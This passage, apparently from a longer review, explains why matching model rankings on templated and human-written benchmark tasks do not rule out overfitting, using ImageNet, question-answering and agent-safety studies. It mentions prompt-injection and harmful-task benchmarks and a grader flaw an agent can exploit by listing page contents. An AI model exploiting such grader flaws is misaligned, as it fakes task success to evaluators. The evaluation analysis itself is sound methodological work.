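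Outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model, but they can change the scaffold or memory around it. Zhong, Xia and colleagues had five models write reusable instructions from their attempts at 28 NIBench tasks, then tested them on those source tasks and on 28 held-out tasks. The closed GPT-5.6-sol improved from 0.726 to 0.976 on the source tasks but fell from 0.821 to 0.798 on the held-out tasks. The closed Claude Opus 4.8 and the open gpt-oss improved on the held-out tasks by 0.131 and 0.117, while two other open models gained 0.030 or less. Whether the instructions helped on held-out tasks did not depend on access to the weights. The researchers ran each condition once and kept the instructions that worked best on the source tasks, which would exaggerate the gains on those tasks but not on the held-out ones.

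Closed models can also help testers check whether the new tasks are harder, as GPT-5.5 did in MAG. If a company plans to use a closed model, the gap between that model's success rates on templated tasks and on the company's own requests matters whatever the cause, and the company can't measure that gap by testing an open model.

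## What matching rankings show and do not show

A tester who runs several models on both templated and human-written tasks can compare the models' rankings as well as their success rates. If the rankings match, that is partial evidence that the templated benchmark measures real capability. But the rankings can match even when every model scores lower on the human-written tasks, and some kinds of overfitting don't change the order.

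### Two ways to compare orders

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, uses each model's position on the two sets. If *d* is the difference between a model's two positions and *n* is the number of models, then without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, looks at every possible pair of models and counts how many pairs come in the same order on both sets:

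τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Both are 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The results below are invented.

| Model | Templated | Human-written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| C | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| D | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
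| E | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

The five models rank in the same order on both sets, so ρ and τ are both 1. Yet each model scores 30 points higher on the templated tasks than on the human-written ones. Both coefficients would still be 1 if the models had scored 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% on the human-written tasks.

If A and B swapped places on the human-written tasks, ρ would fall to 0.9 and τ to 0.8, so one study's ρ is not comparable with another's τ. Swapping D and E instead would lower ρ and τ to the same values, although that swap would hardly matter to someone choosing the best model.

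### Too few models, or models too far apart

Three models can finish in six different orders, so two unrelated tests have a one in six chance of ranking them identically. With five models, the chance is 1 in 120. Partial agreement is much more likely, since two random rankings of five models have a τ of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, compared its ranking of five models with four other rankings. The rank correlation (τ) was 0.60 with LMArena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00 with three benchmarks. The paper rightly treats these figures as descriptive rather than statistically significant.

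Chance can also lower a correlation. Two models a point apart may swap places if a tester reruns the same benchmark. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for finding test questions relevant to a particular use, allows for this by first measuring how well the ranking on a full test set agrees with the ranking on part of the same set. Only agreement below that level suggests that two tests measure different things.

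Adding very weak and very strong models raises the correlation without making the test better at separating models of similar strength. Suppose five similar models rank in unrelated orders on the two sets, with five pairs agreeing and five disagreeing, so τ is 0. The tester then adds three much weaker models and three much stronger ones, which rank in the same places on both sets. Only the original five of the 55 pairs now disagree, so τ rises to 0.82, but the tester still can't tell which of the five similar models is best.

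*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined ten models' scores on cybersecurity tasks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 95% of the variation. But two benchmarks in which models rate software vulnerabilities ranked the models quite differently (τ = 0.29), as did two in which models identify who was behind an attack (τ = 0.24). The benchmarks had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

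### The argument from matching rankings

*Benchmark^2* (2026), a method for assessing benchmarks, treats agreement between rankings as a sign of quality, on the grounds that good tests of similar abilities should rank models similarly. It counts an average τ above 0.7 with other benchmarks in the same field as high consistency.

The same reasoning applies to templates. If models rank in nearly the same order on templated and human-written tasks, they probably didn't gain very different amounts from overfitting to the templates, and the simplest explanation for their order is an ability they use on both kinds of task. Developers tune their models to public benchmarks to different degrees, so if overfitting accounted for much of the templated scores, one model might gain 5 points and another 40. Both would lose that gain on human-written tasks, and the heavily tuned model would drop below others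 that it beat on templated ones.

Matching rankings do not rule out overfitting, because overfitting does not always change the order. In a simple version of the problem, a model's templated score is *c* + *o* and its human-written score is *c* − *d*, where *c* is its capability in percentage points, *o* is what it gains from overfitting, and *d* is how much harder the human-written tasks are. A weaker model overtakes a stronger one on the templated tasks only if its gain from overfitting exceeds the stronger model's gain by more than the stronger model's lead in capability.

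If *o* is the same for every model, the models' ranking doesn't change. The 30-point gaps in the table could come from overfitting, difficulty, or any mixture of the two, and ρ would still be 1. Shared overfitting is quite plausible for agents, because testers often run every model in the same scaffold. If that scaffold contains procedures written for the benchmark's templates, as STeP does for WebArena's, all the models may get similar help from it.

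Overfitting can even differ a lot between models without changing their order, if the stronger models overfit more. Suppose five models score 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% on human-written tasks, and overfitting adds 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 points to their scores on templated tasks. Their templated scores are then 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30%. The rankings match perfectly, although the strongest model gained 20 points more from overfitting than the weakest. The success rates do reveal the difference, because each model's lead over the next is 15 points on the templated tasks but only 10 on the human-written ones. Testers should therefore plot one set of scores against the other rather than report only a rank correlation.

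A matching order is evidence against overfitting that is large in some models and small in others of similar strength. UI Voyager, the phone agent that scored 30.7 points lower on AnyAppBench's new templates, is probably an example of such overfitting. Among the five agents picked out in the earlier table, it fell from third place to last in the original apps. But ρ for those five agents is 0.7, so the correlation can be fairly high even when one agent has probably overfitted.

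Matching rankings also don't rule out a flaw that both task sets share. If both graders have the WebArena fault that lets an agent pass by listing everything on the page, the rankings will match partly because both graders reward that behavior. Both sets might also leave out the same kind of work, such as requests whose results a program can't check.

A lenient grader may barely change the ranking. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of agents' research ability, two judging models graded the same 9,874 checklist items. One passed 82% of them and the other 88%, yet the rankings based on their verdicts correlated at ρ = 0.96. A reader could not tell from the rankings alone that one judge was more lenient, or which judge was right.

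### ImageNet's second test set

The best-known case of scores falling while the ranking stays almost the same comes from image recognition. Researchers had used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for nearly a decade to compare image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. They had reused its test images so often that many people expected the classifiers to have overfitted to them.

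For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took the photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet's builders had also used, chose uploads from a similar period, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions for selecting them. They then tested classifiers from a decade of research, five of which appear in the table.

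| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. The order barely changed, and the changes near the top were between classifiers less than a point apart. A straight line described the relationship well:

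new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope of this line is better evidence against overfitting than the matching order is, because the order could stay the same even if better models overfit more. Later classifiers had benefited from more years of tuning against the same test images. If that tuning had produced much of their apparent progress, their lead over older classifiers should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, a 10-point lead on the original test grew to about 11 points on the new one.

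Recht and colleagues note that their result still doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. If tuning had raised every classifier's score by about the same amount, the scores would all have fallen together and the line would look the same. They thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder, and tested how much the choice of photographs mattered.

For each photograph, they knew what share of the crowd workers had picked it as an example of its class. In their main test set, they tried to match the shares in the original. They made two more sets by favouring photographs that more workers had picked. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original for the main set, 3.2 points lower for the second, and 2.1 points higher for the third. All the photographs had correct labels, and on each set the models' scores still fell close to a straight line when plotted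 against their original scores. Choosing easier or harder photographs therefore moved scores by about 14 points but kept the models in the same general order.

They also gave a simple mathematical account of how this could happen. Suppose that each classifier has a skill *s*, and that the difficulty of the photographs follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its accuracy is then:

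accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If σ is 0 and μ rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 84% to 69%, and that of a classifier with a skill of 0.5 falls from 69% to 50%. Accuracy always increases with skill, so making the photographs harder lowers every score but never changes the ranking. Recht and colleagues present this only as one possible explanation.

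*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the drop. Recht and colleagues had matched photographs using shares estimated from a limited number of workers, and errors in those estimates can make the new photographs harder than they appear. After the later study measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points. The nearly unchanged ranking could not have revealed this, because it was compatible with 11.7 points of shared overfitting or with none.

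The reassuring slope found on ImageNet may not hold for LLM agents. If classifier developers overfitted, they did so mostly by adjusting settings and keeping the versions that scored best on the test. Agent developers can train a model directly on a benchmark's templates or write rules for them, so overfitting could raise their scores much more.

### What question-answering studies found

Three studies from 2025 compared models' rankings on original questions with their rankings on generated or reworded ones. All three tested models on question answering, not on agent tasks.

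*YourBench* (2025) introduces software that generates test questions from documents. The paper used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to recreate seven subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The new questions were harder, so scores fell, but the models' average scores across the subjects put them in the same order as on the original questions (ρ = 1.0). The paper describes testing eight models but gives seven data points for this comparison. Seven models would match perfectly by chance only once in 5,040 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

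Without averaging, the match was much weaker, with a ρ of only 0.30 across the 56 combinations of subject and model. This figure mixes differences between models with differences between subjects, so it doesn't show that the models ranked differently within each subject.

| | Original questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, astronomy | 80% | 40% |
| Model B, astronomy | 70% | 30% |
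| Model A, anatomy | 60% | 60% |
| Model B, anatomy | 50% | 50% |

Model A beats model B in both subjects on both sets of questions, and on average. Yet ρ across the four rows is −0.6, because the generated astronomy questions are much harder than the originals and the generated anatomy questions are not. YourBench's 0.30 may partly reflect such shifts between subjects, along with chance and real differences in how models rank. That value still means the average hides a lot of disagreement in the scores. Someone choosing a model for one subject would need the rank correlation across models within that subject. Testers of agents should likewise calculate it separately for each kind of task, such as calendar or email.

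The match between rankings on generated and human-written questions also depends on which model writes the generated ones. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, took passages from 12 question-answering datasets and had language models write new questions about them. They compared 13 models' rankings on the new questions with their rankings on the datasets' human-written ones. The table shows ρ for some of the models that wrote questions.

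| Question writer | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of five models | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The headline figure is 0.91, but one question writer gave 0.25, and the same mixture of writers gave 0.61 when models had to answer in their own words. A small model such as Llama 3.2 3B makes more mistakes in its answers, but a capable writer can also produce a poor test. GPT-4.1 mini wrote long questions with so much detail that nearly every model got almost everything right, so their scores barely differed.

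Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and the multiple-choice versions needed new wrong options. The questions Llama 4 Maverick wrote itself also gave the best multiple-choice match, so a shared style might have helped. The effect is probably small, because Majurski and Matuszek found little difference when other models did the rewording.

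The third study changed only the wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of almost every question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models on the paraphrases. Most models did worse than on the original questions. On MMLU, for instance, 28 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. But τ between the models' rankings on the original and paraphrased questions was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

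The models varied widely in ability, which helps explain the high correlation. The best averaged 87% on the original questions, while six averaged 24%, about what guessing among four options would give. The top four, which someone looking for the best model would be comparing, were within three points of each other. The 34 models form 561 pairs, so if the top five finished in reverse order and nothing else changed, τ would still be 0.96.

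Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may be a reasonable way to compare models but overestimate how well models handle varied language. Their results are consistent with this, although faulty paraphrases could explain some of the drop in scores, since they relied on automatic checks and only plan to do manual ones. As in ALFWorld-Para, the drop alone doesn't show how much is due to overfitting.

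Agents may be more likely to change rank than models answering multiple-choice questions, because one early misunderstanding can ruin a long task. The few results for agents are mixed. Four Claude models kept their order in Q-DevBench, but rewording erased some agents' leads in ALFWorld-Para. On ALFWorld, PET did worse than the best GPT-2 agent on templated instructions but slightly better on instructions people wrote.

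### Whether a test measures what its name says

A developer choosing a safe model for an agent may check only one safety benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's score on one such benchmark can substitute for its score on another. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If safety benchmarks have it, tests of the same thing should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different things should agree less (discriminant validity).

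Three of the agent-safety benchmarks in the audit had results for the same 18 models. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of other agents' behaviour are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes. The table gives four of the models' scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The R-Judge column is the share of harmless records that the model judged harmless.

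| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score in this column. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an agent can look safe because it is incompetent. R-Judge's official score can also mislead, because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

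These results don't make any of the benchmarks invalid, because each tests a different behaviour. Wang, Han and colleagues stress that a score can only be valid for a particular use. AgentHarm may be a good measure of whether agents complete harmful tasks but a poor guide to whether they resist hidden instructions. In a smaller, earlier study, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found something similar. They ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and got a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 0 means no agreement among the rankings and 1 means complete agreement.

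The audit also shows that correlations from small samples can mislead. Across the first seven models, the ρ between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. Across all 18 models, it was 0.02. When Wang, Han and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Capability benchmarks have nearly the opposite problem, because their rankings can be similar even when they are meant to test different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to test. Rankings on two benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, were often as similar as rankings on two for the same ability. One social bias benchmark, scored by accuracy,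 produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks.

Majurski and Matuszek generated one set of multiple-choice questions from a paper on robotic hands and another from a paper on language-model benchmarks. The two sets ranked the models with a correlation of ρ = 0.91, as high as the headline correlation between generated and human-written questions. The rankings matched even though the two sets test different knowledge, because stronger models tend to do better on both.

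A high rank correlation between templated and human-written tasks could arise in the same way. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test to find out whether machine-translated exam questions can replace questions written in the local language. It compares 29 models' scores on MMLU questions translated into five Nordic and Baltic languages with their scores on tests written in those languages. It then checks whether a model's score on the translated questions helps predict its score on the local test after accounting for the model's size and how well it reads the language.

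How much the translated score added depended on the test's content. For a set of Swedish entrance and professional exams, it explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models (95% interval 3.8% to 25.3%). For a test of facts about Sweden, Thellmann and colleagues could not distinguish its contribution from chance, although τ between the rankings was 0.51. That test also required free-form answers, so its format may explain part of the difference.

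Testers could do the same with agents. They would first predict each model's success on human-written office tasks from its general capability, measured perhaps by its scores on unrelated benchmarks, and then see whether adding its WorkBench score improves the prediction. If it doesn't, the matching order shows only that generally stronger models do better on both kinds of task. This test requires many more than five models. Even a templated score that improves the prediction can overstate success on human-written tasks by 30 points.

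### When the order is enough

Someone choosing among equally priced models mainly needs to know which is best. In the invented table at the start, the templated benchmark identifies the best model, so its 30-point error doesn't matter for this choice. But the top of the ranking matters more to a buyer than the overall correlation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on commonsense benchmarks with their rankings on other language tasks. A model's rank typically differed by six or seven places between the two kinds of test, and the top three models on each had little overlap.

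Accurate scores don't guarantee the right order either. If two models have true success rates of 71% and 70%, an error of one point in each can reverse them. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) addresses this problem in the 80-task version of its 350-task coding benchmark. It selects tasks that keep scores close to those on the full set, and penalises any selection that reverses two systems more than five points apart.

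When models differ in price, their ranking is not enough to choose between them. A company might pay twice as much for model A if it completes 60% of requests and model B completes 30%, but not if B completes 59%, even though A ranks first in both cases.

Forecasts also require actual success rates, not just rankings. A company that sends model A 1,000 requests and relies on its templated score would expect 100 failures but get 400. If the company deployed only agents with success rates above 80%, it would choose the right model but wrongly deploy it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) makes a related point about its own test, which chooses questions according to a model's estimated ability. Like CAISI's formula, the test needs the numerical difference between ability and difficulty, not just the order of the questions.

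A consistent gap can help predict a new model's score. If the five models in the table all lose 30 points on the human-written tasks, a sixth that scores 75% on the templates will probably score about 45% on those tasks. This assumes that the sixth model resembles the others. A model trained on the templates could score far lower, so the company would still have to test the sixth model on human-written tasks before relying on the prediction.

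Safety thresholds also depend on absolute success rates, and an error in either direction can matter. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once an agent can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. If the agent completes 45% of the templated versions but 60% of the human-written ones, it has already passed the threshold, but the developer could not tell from the templated score. This could happen even if both versions ranked every model in the same order.
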